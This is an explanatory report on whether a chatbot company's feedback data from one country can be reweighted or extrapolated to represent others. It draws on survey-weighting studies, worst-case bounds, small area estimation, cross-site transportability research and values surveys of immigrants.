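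Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the estimate more stable. If the company caps the weight of 50 at 10, the rare group counts for about 17% of the weighted data instead of 50%, and much of the original coverage error returns.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, so the figures are approximate. It also measures only precision. A hundred Indonesian immigrants in the United States could give a precise estimate of what people like them think but a poor estimate of what people in Indonesia think, because people who emigrate may differ from people who stay. Using estimated group sizes instead of known ones also generally makes the final estimates more variable, according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026).

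### What home ratings show without the conditions

A company that doubts both conditions can still calculate *worst-case bounds*, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. It relies only on the fact that the share of people abroad who prefer A must be between 0% and 100%. Setting that share to 0% and then to 100% gives the lowest and highest possible shares for the whole target population.

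Suppose the home country has 4% of the target population, and 73% of people there prefer A:

lowest = 0.04 × 73 + 0.96 × 0 = 2.9%

highest = 0.04 × 73 + 0.96 × 100 = 98.9%

The bounds are 96 percentage points apart, equal to the uncovered share of the target population, and more home ratings would not bring them closer. If the missing country made up 4% of the target population instead, the bounds would be 70.1% and 74.1%. To prove from home ratings alone that at least half the target population prefers A, the company would need to cover about 68.5% of that population, because 0.685 × 73% ≈ 50%.

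The lower bound of 2.9% assumes that nobody abroad prefers A, which is hard to believe. A *sensitivity analysis* replaces this extreme with a series of milder assumptions and shows which would change the conclusion. Let d be the largest difference between average preferences at home and abroad that the company will consider. The true average can then differ from the home figure by at most 0.96 × d.

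| Largest difference considered (d) | Possible share of the target population preferring A |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 63.4% to 82.6% |
| 24 points | 50.0% to 96.0% |
| 39 points | 35.6% to 98.9% |

Response A keeps its majority unless people abroad are at least about 24 points less favorable to it than people at home. Whether a gap that large is plausible depends on the subject. In the surveys discussed earlier, Americans differed from Turks by 7.5 points and from Russians by 42 on democracy and the economy. On homosexuality, they differed from Indians by 39. These surveys measured opinions, not preferences between chatbot responses, but they suggest that a 24-point gap is possible on a divisive question.

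The company can also test its weights on a question that people in both places have answered. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* suggests choosing a variable similar to the one of interest and checking whether it has the same relation to people's traits in the company's data as in a reliable reference survey. For the job abroad, the company could ask home users a World Values Survey question about duty to parents, weight their answers to match India's mix of age and education, and compare the result with Indians' answers. A large mismatch would be strong evidence that age and education don't explain the difference between the countries, and would suggest a realistic value for d. A close match would make the weights more credible for the job abroad, but would be little evidence of their accuracy on a question about alcohol or politics.

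## How well have surveys repaired coverage gaps inside one country?

Even within one country, weighting has removed most of the coverage error in some surveys and little of it in others. It worked best when every important group had some members in the data and the weighting traits predicted the answers. For most health questions in Michigan, weighting on seven traits largely made up for leaving out people without home internet. American landline polls used a similar list of traits but still misjudged the 2010 election because they missed people who had only mobile phones. Pollsters fixed this by calling mobile phones.

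### People without internet

In *Internet Surveys*, Dever, Rafferty and Valliant (2008) tested whether weighting could make up for people whom a web survey can't reach. They used a 2003 telephone health survey of 3,532 adults in Michigan, about two-thirds of whom had internet at home. Since everyone had answered by phone, they could set aside the people without it, weight the rest, and compare the result with the full survey. Any difference would come from coverage, because nonresponse and the kind of interview were the same for both.

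The first of three sets of weights matched Michigan's adults on age alone. The second used the four traits the health survey normally relied on: age, race, sex and Hispanic origin. The third used seven: age, race and ethnicity, sex, education, employment, marital status and whether there were children at home. Of 25 yes/no health measures, 21 still differed from the full survey at the 10% significance level with the first set, 17 with the second and 5 with the third.

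| Measure | Full survey | Online people only | Weighted by age | Weighted by four traits | Weighted by seven traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good to excellent health | 84.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Exercised in the past month | 78.2% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| Current smoker | 25.8% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 26.3% |
| Takes medicine for high blood pressure | 74.6% | 74.1% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 79.2% |
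| Told they have high cholesterol | 37.5% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 39.4% |

Weighting made the estimate of blood pressure medicine use worse. Among people diagnosed with high blood pressure, 74.1% of those online and 75.1% of those offline took medicine, so leaving out the offline patients caused almost no error. The seven-trait weights then created an error of 4.6 points. Two differences between the groups had probably been canceling out, as in the earlier example of approval among young and old people. Weighting by age raised the estimate, which suggests that older patients take medicine more often. Offline patients were older on average but took medicine at about the same rate, so they probably took it less often than online patients of the same age. The weights corrected for the age difference but not for this lower use.

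Weighting by the seven traits worked well for most other measures, partly because no broad group was entirely offline. Home internet reached 36% of people aged 65 or over, 40% of those who hadn't finished high school and 41% of those with family incomes under $20,000. The analyst could count the people with internet in these groups more heavily to represent similar people without it.

Dever and colleagues also checked conditional similarity by testing whether having internet at home still helped predict each measure in a regression that included the seven traits and income. At the 5% level, it did for only three of the 25 measures: exercise, high cholesterol and current smoking. A larger survey might have detected more differences. They couldn't include income in the weights because 23% of the population records lacked it. They warn that their results don't apply to volunteer web surveys,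 which may omit whole groups.

A later national survey helps explain why age weighting did so little. Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, analyzed 402,578 telephone interviews from 2017. Only 15% of adults had not used the internet in the past 30 days, but 38.2% of these nonusers reported fair or poor health, compared with 14.8% of internet users. A survey of internet users alone would therefore have a coverage error of 0.15 × (14.8 − 38.2), or −3.5 percentage points, in the share reporting fair or poor health.

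Hsia and colleagues measured this error without trying to correct it, but they give results by age and education, which are enough to estimate what simple weighting would have done. The last two columns below are estimates from the post-stratification formula, using their figures and rough shares of US adults in each group.

| Measure | Error without weighting | Error after weighting by age | Error after weighting by education |
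| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair or poor health | −3.5 points | −3.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Current smoking | −0.7 points | −1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Binge drinking | +1.4 points | +0.3 points | +1.4 points |

Weighting by age works for binge drinking because binge drinking falls steeply with age, and above age 45 internet users and non-users binge at similar rates. It fails for health because internet users and non-users differ greatly within each age band. At ages 55 to 64, 18.9% of internet users and 46.0% of non-users reported fair or poor health. Among people without a high school diploma, internet users smoked more than non-users (30.5% against 22.3%), but among college graduates they smoked less (6.2% against 9.8%). The overall error for smoking was small because these larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. No single set of weights in the table is best for all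 three questions.

### Looking for better weighting traits

For *A Deeper Dive into the Digital Divide* (2022), Dutwin and Buskirk searched much more widely for traits that distinguish offline people. They went through nearly 5,000 variables from more than a dozen surveys and found 542 that differed substantially between households with and without internet. Offline people, for example, knew less about politics and science and were more isolated. Dutwin and Buskirk narrowed the list to 38 variables and put them in a new survey. According to their slides on an earlier stage of the work, *A Deep Dive into the Digital Divide* (2017), the sample was 1,373 people with internet and 1,058 without.

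They then built a propensity model from ten traits, including standard ones such as age, education and income, and others covering knowledge of technology, political activity and entertainment. They tested the model on the online respondents by comparing ordinary raking with raking that also used the propensity weights. Adding the weights reduced the average error across 19 further questions from 2.2 points to 0.8.

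| Question | Error with raking alone | Error with propensity weights added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has heard of genetically modified organisms | 3.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Thinks the benefits of science outweigh the harm | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |
| In fair or poor health | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Knows how long a senator's term is | 2.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Has ever visited a public library | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

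Estimates of library visits and knowledge of senators' terms kept most of their error. So did the estimate of employment, although employment was one of the ten traits in the model. The estimated employed share was about 2 percentage points too high with raking and about 2 points too low with the new weights.

This is the most successful repair by weighting among the internet studies, but Dutwin and Buskirk needed interviews with offline people to learn that knowledge of technology was worth weighting on and to estimate how much weight to give it.

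Dutwin has continued to recommend interviewing offline people as well. In *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels*, Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen (2023) advise survey panels to offer them telephone interviews. Their employer, the research organization NORC, runs such a panel, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. But they give a reason to doubt that population statistics could replace the interviews. Among offline households, 58% said the main reason they had no internet at home was a lack of need or interest, and only 18% said it was too expensive. A census may record people's income, but not their interest in going online.

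Web surveys leave out people who don't use the internet, but the resulting errors have generally shrunk as more people have gone online. Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, used face-to-face surveys from 28 countries to measure these errors between 2010 and 2019, when internet use rose from 69% to 85% of people. In 2019 internet users were on average 8.6% younger than the whole population, but their average life satisfaction was only 1.4% higher. Coverage still ranged from 70% in Romania to 99% in the Netherlands. Gaia and colleagues measured errors within each country and did not test whether weighting could remove them. They also cite Australian research by Kocar and Biddle (2023), where online and offline people differed on more than half of the measures, but the offline group was small enough that leaving it out caused mostly minor errors.

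### People with only a mobile phone

While internet coverage was improving, landline coverage in the United States was getting worse. By late 2009, a quarter of households had mobile phones but no landline, so polls that called only landlines missed them. In Pew surveys, 41% of mobile-only respondents were under 30, compared with 7% of people reached by landline. Mobile-only respondents were also less likely to be married or own a home.

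In *Assessing the Cell Phone Challenge to Survey Research in 2010*, Christian, Keeter and colleagues (2010) measured how well weighting made up for the people landline surveys miss. They took Pew surveys that had called both landlines and cell phones, weighted the landline interviews on their own, and compared the results with those from the full sample. The estimates differed by at least 3 percentage points on 29 of 72 questions. In the landline estimates, 65% owned a desktop computer, compared with 58% in the full sample, and 37% supported legal marijuana, compared with 41%. The share reporting that someone in their household had recently been out of work and looking for a job was 49%, compared with 54% in the full sample.

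Coverage error grew as mobile-only households became more common. Adding mobile-only people to a landline sample changed the average estimate by 0.7 points in 2006 and by 1.6 points in 2010, when mobile-only households were about twice as common. The questions weren't all the same, but the increase is roughly what the coverage error formula predicts if the uncovered share doubles and the difference between covered and uncovered people stays about the same. Adding everyone reached by mobile, including people who also had a landline, changed the average estimate by 2.1 points.

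These errors were small for most purposes but large enough to matter in a close election. Keeter, Christian and Dimock (2010), in *The Growing Gap between Landline and Dual Frame Election Polls*, compared landline interviews with the full sample of landline and cell phone interviews in three polls before the 2010 midterm elections. On average, the Republican lead was 5.1 points larger in the landline interviews than in the full sample. In the final poll, Republicans led by 12 points in the landline interviews and 6 in the full sample. They led by about 7 in the nearly complete national vote count.

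Keeter and colleagues had weighted the landline interviews by sex, age, education, race and ethnicity, region and population density. The weights failed mainly because young people with landlines voted differently from other young people. Among registered voters under 30, the Democrats led by 4 points in the landline interviews but by 15 in the full sample. Counting young landline owners more heavily gave young people the right share of the poll but did not correct their average answer. Among voters aged 50 and over, the two samples gave nearly the same result.

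Calling mobile phones brought the missing voters into the data. Pew could then weight respondents by phone type, because a government health survey supplied the national totals. The table shows the average Republican lead among likely voters as Pew adds more of the mobile interviews to the sample.

| People in the sample | Average Republican lead |
| --- | --- |
| Reached by landline | 12.7 points |
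| Reached by landline, plus mobile-only people | 9.5 points |
| Reached by landline or mobile | 7.6 points |

Mobile-only people accounted for about 3 of the 5 points, and the rest came from people who had both kinds of phone but answered their mobile. Pew had to call mobiles to discover either part. Among people with both kinds of phone, Republicans led by 12 points with those reached by landline and by 5 with those reached by mobile. Landline polls could in principle have reached everyone in this group, so this part of the error was closer to nonresponse than to coverage error.

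### The Xbox election study

A very unrepresentative sample can still give an accurate estimate. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 345,858 Xbox users during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

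Wang and colleagues corrected the answers with multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP). They asked each person's sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in the 2008 election. The combinations of answers defined 176,256 groups. They took the size of each group in the electorate from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. State estimates were off by 2.5 points on average. The method worked even for women aged 65 and over, who are rare among game console users. The Xbox estimate of Obama's support among them was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

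This worked partly because the sample, though skewed, was very large. If 7% of participants were women, there were about 24,000 of them. Many of the 176,256 groups must have had few members or none, but every age band, state and party had some. The regression could therefore estimate each trait's effect on voting and combine these effects to predict the answer for an empty group.

The other reason is that party and past vote predict a person's next vote very well. Someone who voted for Obama in 2008 and calls themselves a Democrat will probably vote for Obama again, whether or not they own an Xbox. The remaining errors fit this explanation. The Xbox estimates were within about a point of the exit poll for white Democrats, white Republicans and women in either party. They were 7 points too high for white moderates and 5 points too high for white independents, whose politics predict their vote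 less well.

These subgroup checks are approximate because exit polls also have errors. The study also covered only one election, with two main candidates and an unusually good set of predictors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to opinion on social, economic and cultural issues, but they tested it only on voting.

### Weighting volunteer panels

Pew tested weighting on a broader set of questions and got worse results. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) took answers from more than 30,000 interviews, conducted through three companies whose survey panels anyone online can join. They compared these with 24 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys, on subjects such as voting, volunteering, technology, health insurance and family life. Most of the error probably came from who volunteered for the panels,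 since only about a tenth of Americans were offline and unable to take part.

The researchers first weighted the data by demographics (age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region). They then added four political traits: party, ideology, voter registration and whether someone was an evangelical Christian. They also compared raking with propensity weighting and with *matching*, in which the analyst takes a representative set of people, finds the most similar volunteer for each, and discards the other volunteers.

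| Weighting | Average error over 24 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and politics | 6.3 points |
| Best result with any method | 6.0 points |

Even the best method removed only about 30% of the error. The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding the political traits reduced the average error by 1.4 points, while no complex method beat raking by more than 0.3. More interviews made little difference. With raking on both sets of traits, the average error was 6.3 points for samples of both 2,000 and 8,000 people, even though the calculated margin of error shrank from ±1.8 points to ±0.5.

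The political traits helped most on political questions. Weighting on both sets of traits cut the average error on questions about voting and contacting officials from 22.3 points to 10.6. The political traits made almost no difference to the error on questions about family and slightly increased it on questions about personal finance. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy conclude that people who join survey panels differ from other Americans in ways that the nine traits don't fully capture.

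This helps explain why the Pew results differ from the Xbox study's. Both adjusted for party and ideology, but Xbox users said which candidate they preferred, while Pew's political benchmarks measured whether people voted. Party predicts candidate preference much better than it predicts turnout. The Xbox study also used MRP, which Pew did not test, so the method may explain some of the difference. But the methods Pew did test performed so similarly that the questions and traits are the more likely explanation.

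Weighting can also change estimates that have no benchmark to check them against. Support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, was 51% after raking on demographics and 46% after adding the political traits. The lower figure is more believable because the panels probably had too many Democrats, but there is no official count to confirm it.

The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) reports the same weakness in a more recent test. A volunteer panel weighted by demographics still differed from a Pew reference survey on volunteering and party affiliation.

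### How a missing country differs

The gaps in these surveys were small compared with a missing country. The offline third of Michigan's adults differed from the rest by at most 16 points on any of the 25 health measures, so leaving them out caused errors of less than 6 points. In the earlier six-country example, using only American feedback left out 91% of adults and caused an error of 46 points on homosexuality. Removing 30% of that error, as Pew's best weighting method did, would leave 32 points. Removing about 70%, as weighting on the seven traits did for general health in Michigan, would leave about 14 points, still more than any error in the Michigan data before weighting. Weighting might not remove either share of a difference between countries.

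A chatbot company would also have trouble finding traits that predict answers as well as party predicts an American's vote. Democrats in Ohio and Florida face the same candidates, so their party means much the same thing in both states. An Indian voter has no equivalent American party, and being religious or college-educated may go with different opinions in India than in the United States. Wang and colleagues could also look up how many voters belonged to each party. A chatbot company might find that India has more religious people than its home country, but it would still need to know how religion affects Indians' answers.

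If the Xbox had been sold only to men, the study's regression would have had no data on how women's votes differ from men's, and Wang and colleagues would have had to assume a difference or ignore it. A company with ratings only from its home country has the same problem with every other country. Offline people in Michigan also had no chance of being in the weighted data, but they shared a state, its laws and its health system with people who were online. Even so, the weights relied on the assumption that online and offline people with the same traits had similar health. Dever and colleagues note that if traits predict health differently in the two groups, researchers need samples from both.

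Weighting landline polls on six traits still gave the wrong answer for people under 30, even though the mobile-only voters they missed lived in the same cities as landline owners and chose between the same parties. Pew knew this only because it had also called mobiles. A company with ratings only from its home country could make a similar error and would have no equivalent check.

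## Can findings be carried to countries that supplied no data?

Researchers can sometimes predict results in a place they have no data from, but the errors are often large, and it takes data from many other places to find out how large. In one test, ten American trials of an energy-saving program overestimated its effect at 101 later sites by a third to a half, even after researchers adjusted for differences between households. A company with feedback from one country has less evidence, because data from a single country can't show how much countries differ. Immigrants living there only partly represent the people in the countries they left, since in surveys their values tend to lie about midway between those of their old and new countries.

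### Energy reports at 111 sites

Opower, an American company, mails households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggest ways to save. Utilities tested the letters in randomized trials, so the savings can be measured by comparing households that got them with households that didn't. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households, to test how well savings at early sites predict savings at later ones.

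For the first ten sites, Allcott had detailed data on about 508,000 households and could work out which kinds of household saved more. Homes with electric heat, for example, saved about one percentage point more than others. Allcott then predicted the average saving at the next 101 sites in two ways. One used a regression to adjust the early average for each difference in household traits. The other reweighted the early households to match the later sites' average traits.

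| | Average saving | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ten sites, no adjustment | about 1.7% | about +0.4 points |
| Prediction by reweighting | 1.67% | +0.41 points |
| Prediction by regression | 1.92% | +0.66 points |
| Actual result at the 101 later sites | 1.26% | |

Reweighting barely changed the error, and the regression made it worse. At the later sites 36% of homes had electric heat, compared with 12% at the first ten, so the regression predicted larger savings, but savings fell. The predictions for individual sites had no correlation with the actual savings there. More flexible methods might not have helped much either. When Allcott used them to predict savings at each of the first ten sites from the other nine, they cut the typical error by only about 5%.

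The way utilities joined the program explains much of this. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt it, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Many utilities began with heavy users, who had more to save, and expanded to other households later. For-profit utilities mostly waited for early results, and their customers saved less. A chatbot company doesn't choose its launch country at random either. If it starts where it expects the warmest reception, users there will probably be more enthusiastic than users elsewhere, even those of the same age and education.

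Allcott also explains why the number of sites matters. To carry a result from one site to another, a researcher must assume that similar people respond identically in both, which Allcott calls "rarely plausible." With many sites, the researcher need only assume that the differences between sites average out, as they will across a large number of sites picked at random. They can't average out when all the data comes from one country. They also didn't average out across Opower's first ten sites, which weren't selected at random.

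### Predictions from one country to another

All of Opower's sites were in the United States. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015) tests predictions across countries, using a natural experiment. Whether a couple's first two children are the same sex is close to random, and in many countries parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child than parents of one of each. Comparing the two groups of mothers therefore shows how the children's sexes affect family size and the mother's employment. Censuses record the necessary facts, so the researchers could measure these effects in many countries and years, use the results from one census to predict those from another, and check the predictions against the measured effects.

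The predictions were better when the two places were closer in geography, education, calendar year and the share of mothers in the labor force. Adding more places did not by itself bring the error toward zero, because averaging over more places gives a more precise estimate for the average place, and the target may be far from average. The error fell toward zero when Dehejia and colleagues used the relation between traits and errors to pick the best-matched place for each target, but it was still sizable compared with the effect they were trying to predict.

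The researchers had to compare many pairs of countries to learn which traits make one country's results useful for predicting another's. A company with feedback only from the United States cannot make those comparisons. It could borrow a measure such as the cultural distances described earlier, and might conclude that its data suit Canada better than Egypt, but it would still have only American data to use for both.

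Studies of aid programs are often poor guides to one another too. For *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Vivalt collected evaluations of programs in developing countries, such as deworming, school meals and small loans, and found that results varied widely between studies of the same program. In 2019 slides on this work, which cover 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of program, Vivalt estimates how well one could predict the result of a similar study without knowing anything about its setting. For the median combination of program and outcome, the prediction would get the direction of the effect right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. If a program raised school attendance by 4 percentage points on average, a forecast for a new place would typically be off by almost 9 points.

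Some programs were much more predictable. Forecasts would get the direction of the effect right at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, text-message reminders on attendance, and cash payments on enrollment when the payments depend on school attendance or similar behavior. For small loans and financial training, forecasts would be only slightly better than a coin flip on most outcomes. Larger studies would not have helped much, because chance variation from sampling accounted for only 9% of the differences between results.

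Knowing more about each study helped more for some outcomes than for others. For each program and outcome, Vivalt picked the study characteristic that best explained the differences between studies' results. Accounting for that characteristic removed about two-thirds of the variation in deworming's effect on children's weight but only 4% of the variation in its effect on height. Choosing the characteristic after seeing the results makes it look more useful than it would be for a new forecast.

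Part of this variation comes from differences between the programs, since a loan scheme in one country may have different terms from a scheme in another. Opower sent nearly the same letter everywhere, so the energy trials are a cleaner test of how much populations and local conditions matter. Savings still ranged from 0.5% to 2.6% across the 111 sites.

### Effects are easier to carry over than values

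These three studies predict treatment effects, meaning how much something changes an outcome. A company that trains a model on feedback often wants to know what people value, not how much something would change those values. None of the studies tested whether researchers can predict one country's values from another's, so they are only indirect evidence on that question.

In principle, values, such as approval rates, should be harder to carry over than effects. Allcott points out that carrying over an effect requires only that similar people in the two places respond by the same amount, even if they start from different levels. Suppose that shortening a chatbot's answers raises approval from 60% to 70% in the home country and from 30% to 40% in a country that supplied no data. The effect is 10 points in both, so the company could correctly carry it over. If it carried over the home approval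 rate instead, its estimate would be 30 points too high.

This difference is in what the researcher has to assume, and a level may not always be harder to predict in practice. Electricity use, for instance, depends heavily on the weather, so a researcher who knows the weather can predict much of it. No one has found an equally good predictor of what people think about duty to parents.

Preference data fall somewhere between the two. When a user compares two responses, a habit of rating generously or harshly affects both, so countries with different rating habits can still produce the same comparisons. But if people in one country like a response because it tells the user to decide alone, and people in another dislike it for the same reason, their comparisons will differ. For advice of that kind, applying one country's preferences to another is about as risky as applying its opinions.

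Some effects carry over well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published psychology findings, using the same procedure everywhere. It included 15,305 participants in 125 groups from 36 countries and territories, and tested each finding in about half of the groups. Results differed little between Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and other societies. The size of an effect depended more on which finding was tested than on where.

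This is the best evidence here that a missing country need not be a problem, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to chatbot feedback. First, only 15 of the 28 findings held up in the original direction by the usual standard of significance. An effect that is close to zero everywhere can't vary much between countries, so some of the agreement may only reflect the absence of an effect. Second, Klein and colleagues measured how people respond to an experimental change, while the surveys discussed earlier found large differences between countries in what people approve of. People in different countries can respond similarly to a change and still differ in what they approve of, as in the example of shorter answers.

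The more a finding depends on what people believe is right, the weaker the case for applying it to countries that supplied no data. A company has better grounds for carrying over the finding that "users are more satisfied when the answer comes first" than the finding that "users think the answer should favor personal independence," but even the first is a guess until someone tests it in those countries.

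### Small area estimation

Official statisticians routinely deal with places missing from their data, using methods they call *small area estimation*. Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, defines this as producing reliable estimates for areas with "only small samples or no samples." Governments use the results to decide, for example, which districts should get funds.

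The standard method dates from 1979, when Robert Fay and Roger Herriot estimated average incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents. According to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), they predicted each place's income from tax returns, housing data and the income of the surrounding county, then combined the prediction with what the survey found in the place itself. Applied to countries, the formula is

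estimate = γ × (the country's own survey result) + (1 − γ) × (the regression's prediction)

γ = A / (A + V)

Here V is the sampling variance of the country's own result, which is large when few people answered. A is the variance of countries' true values around the regression's predictions. If the true values lie close to the predictions, A is small and the prediction gets most of the weight.

Suppose the regression predicts that 50% of people in a country approve of a response, but 70% of the people surveyed there do. Countries typically differ from the regression's predictions by 10 points, so A is 100. The last column of the table assumes that the regression and A are known exactly, so the real errors would be somewhat larger.

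| People surveyed in the country | Standard error of their result | Weight on their result (γ) | Estimate | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 100 | 5 points | 0.8 | 66% | 4.5 points |
| About 6 | 20 points | 0.2 | 54% | 8.9 points |
| None | none | 0 | 50% | 10 points |

In the last row, the estimate is just the regression's prediction, as it is for an empty group in MRP. *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022), which applies the method to districts in Peru, also sets γ to zero for an area without data.

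The regression can give more weight to data from some places than from others. *Small Area Estimation with Spatially Varying Natural Exponential Families* (2015) describes a version in which the relation between traits and answers can vary by place. For an area without data, the statistician estimates that relation mainly from nearby areas. A researcher could do something similar with countries, using cultural distance instead of miles, so that Malaysians' answers would count for more than Americans' in an estimate for Indonesia. This requires data from Malaysia or another country that resembles Indonesia.

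A check in Burkina Faso shows how much an area's own survey data can matter. *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries* (Edochie, 2024) compared poverty estimates based on a survey and geospatial data with estimates based on a recent census. They were highly correlated in areas the survey had reached but only moderately correlated in areas it had not, even though the unsurveyed areas were in the same country and the geospatial data covered all of them.

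The typical error of 10 points in the table's last row is the square root of A, so a statistician who doesn't know A can't say how far off the estimate might be. *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model* (2026) notes that in practice A is unknown and that statisticians must estimate it from the data. Fay and Herriot's way of doing this, as *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* gives it, is to look for the value of A that satisfies

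Σ (result in area i − prediction for area i)² / (V_i + A) = m − p

where m is the number of areas with data and p is the number of coefficients in the regression. The left side adds up how far the areas fall from their predictions, relative to how far they should fall if A is right. If the areas are more scattered than sampling error can explain, A has to be larger to bring the sum down to m − p.

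With one country, the simplest regression has one coefficient, a common starting level. The best fit sets it equal to that country's result, so the prediction matches the result exactly. The left side of the equation is then zero whatever A is, and the right side is 1 − 1, also zero. Since every value of A satisfies the equation, the data are equally compatible with all countries agreeing or differing enormously.

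A second country makes an estimate possible. If 73% of people approve in one country and 40% in the other, each with a standard error of 1 point, the regression predicts 56.5% for both. The equation becomes 2 × 16.5² / (1 + A) = 1, which gives an A of about 544 and a typical difference of 23 points. This estimate is very rough, since any typical difference above about 10 points would fit the data by the usual 95% standard. If the statistician also uses a trait such as national income, the regression has two coefficients, m − p returns to zero, and A again cannot be estimated from the two countries.

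A company with feedback from one country could take A from the World Values Survey instead, but it would have to assume that countries differ as much in how they judge chatbot responses as in how they answer the survey.

### Immigrants as stand-ins

A company that has launched only in the United States will have some users who were born in Mexico, India or Indonesia. If it knew who they were, it could give their ratings more weight and treat them as representatives of their countries of origin. Surveys of immigrants suggest that this would reduce the error but still leave a large one.

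*Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Norris and Inglehart, 2012) used World Values Survey and European Values Study data to compare the values of Muslims in Western countries with those of people in mostly Muslim countries and of the Western majority. It concluded that the migrants fell roughly midway between the other two groups. The table uses group averages from the working-paper version, Inglehart and Norris (2009). Each scale runs from 0 to 100. Sexual liberalization means acceptance of abortion, divorce and homosexuality. The last column shows how much smaller the error would be if researchers used Western Muslims, instead of Western Christians, to represent Muslims in Muslim countries.

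| Scale | Muslims in Muslim countries | Muslims in Western countries | Christians in Western countries | Error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values | 82.5 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 68% |
| Support for democracy | 70.8 | 75.4 | 81.3 | 56% |
| Sexual liberalization | 23.6 | 37.1 | 50.4 | 50% |
| Gender equality | 57.0 | 75.3 | 82.2 | 27% |

On sexual liberalization, using data from Western Muslims would halve the error, from 26.8 points to 13.5. On gender equality, the error would fall only from 25.2 points to 18.3. A company therefore couldn't just double the difference it sees, because immigrants aren't always halfway. It also couldn't easily guess which subjects need the larger correction. Inglehart and Norris expected migrants to hold on to childhood views of gender roles more firmly than to political views, but gender equality was the subject on which Western Muslims were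 closest to the Western majority.

The comparison is rough. The surveys identified people by religion, not birthplace, so the "migrants" would include converts and people born in the West. The averages for Muslim countries cover 20 nations, from Saudi Arabia to Indonesia, and Western Muslims may come mostly from a few of them. However, studies of particular groups have found much the same pattern. Inglehart and Norris describe one in which Mexicans in the United States had values slightly closer to those of Anglo-Americans than to those of people in Mexico. In another, immigrants to Spain from several regions generally fell about halfway between Spaniards and people in their countries of origin.

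Immigrants could fall between people in their home and host countries through selection, since those who leave may have already differed from their neighbors, or through adaptation, since people may change after they arrive. In a hypothetical country that supplied no data, 20% of people have an independent outlook, and 80% of them prefer response A, which tells the user to decide alone. Among everyone else, 25% prefer A, so the national figure is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 25, or 36%.

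People with an independent outlook are four times as likely to emigrate, so they make up half of those who leave. On departure, 52.5% of emigrants prefer A (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 25). After some years in the new country, a fifth of those who had preferred B switch to A, which raises A's share by 9.5 points.

| Group | Prefer A |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone in the missing country | 36% |
| Emigrants when they leave | 52.5% |
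| The same emigrants some years later | 62% |
| The home country's users | 73% |

If a company used these immigrants to represent their country of origin, its estimate would be 26 points too high. Selection would account for 16.5 points and adaptation for 9.5. This error is smaller than the 37 points from using all home-country users, but the company would see only the 62%. It would see the same figure if preference for A in the missing country were 62% and emigrants were typical of the people there.

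Interviewing recent arrivals would reduce the error from adaptation. The study of Mexicans in the United States found that people who had been there for more than 20 years had values slightly closer to Americans' than more recent arrivals did. This may be adaptation, but the earlier arrivals may also have differed from the later ones when they came, and those who felt least at home may have gone back. Selection is harder to detect because even a perfect survey of people on the day they arrive leaves out everyone who stayed behind, so measuring it requires answers from the country of origin. Inglehart and Norris suspect that selection explains part of their own result.

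Weighting by religion instead of birthplace would probably work worse. Inglehart and Norris found that, with age, sex, income, education and several other traits held constant, people in mostly Muslim countries scored about 8 points lower on gender equality and 10 points lower on sexual liberalization. Being Muslim oneself was associated with a difference of less than 1 point on either scale. They also cite earlier research in which Nigerian Muslims' basic values were closer to those of Nigerian Christians than to those of Indian Muslims. A Muslim in Ohio may therefore be a poor guide to opinion in Jakarta. These results are fairly direct evidence against conditional similarity between countries, at least for the traits such surveys record.

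Immigrants are more useful for showing the direction of a difference. On all four scales in the table, Western Muslims differed from Western Christians in the same direction as people in Muslim countries did, but by less. If that holds for a company's question, the gap between its immigrant users and its other users is a minimum for the gap between the two countries. In the invented example, immigrants are at 62% and home users at 73%, so the company could conclude that the true gap is at least 11 points, but not that it is 37. The company could not then justify assuming a difference of zero in the sensitivity analysis described earlier.

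The minimum can be too high if emigrants are unusual in the other direction, as when a religious minority leaves a mostly secular country, or if living abroad strengthens their attachment to their original culture. Inglehart and Norris mention studies of young British Bangladeshis who turned to revivalist Islam because they felt alienated from the West. A company that relied on such a group's ratings could overestimate how far opinion in Bangladesh differs from opinion in Britain.

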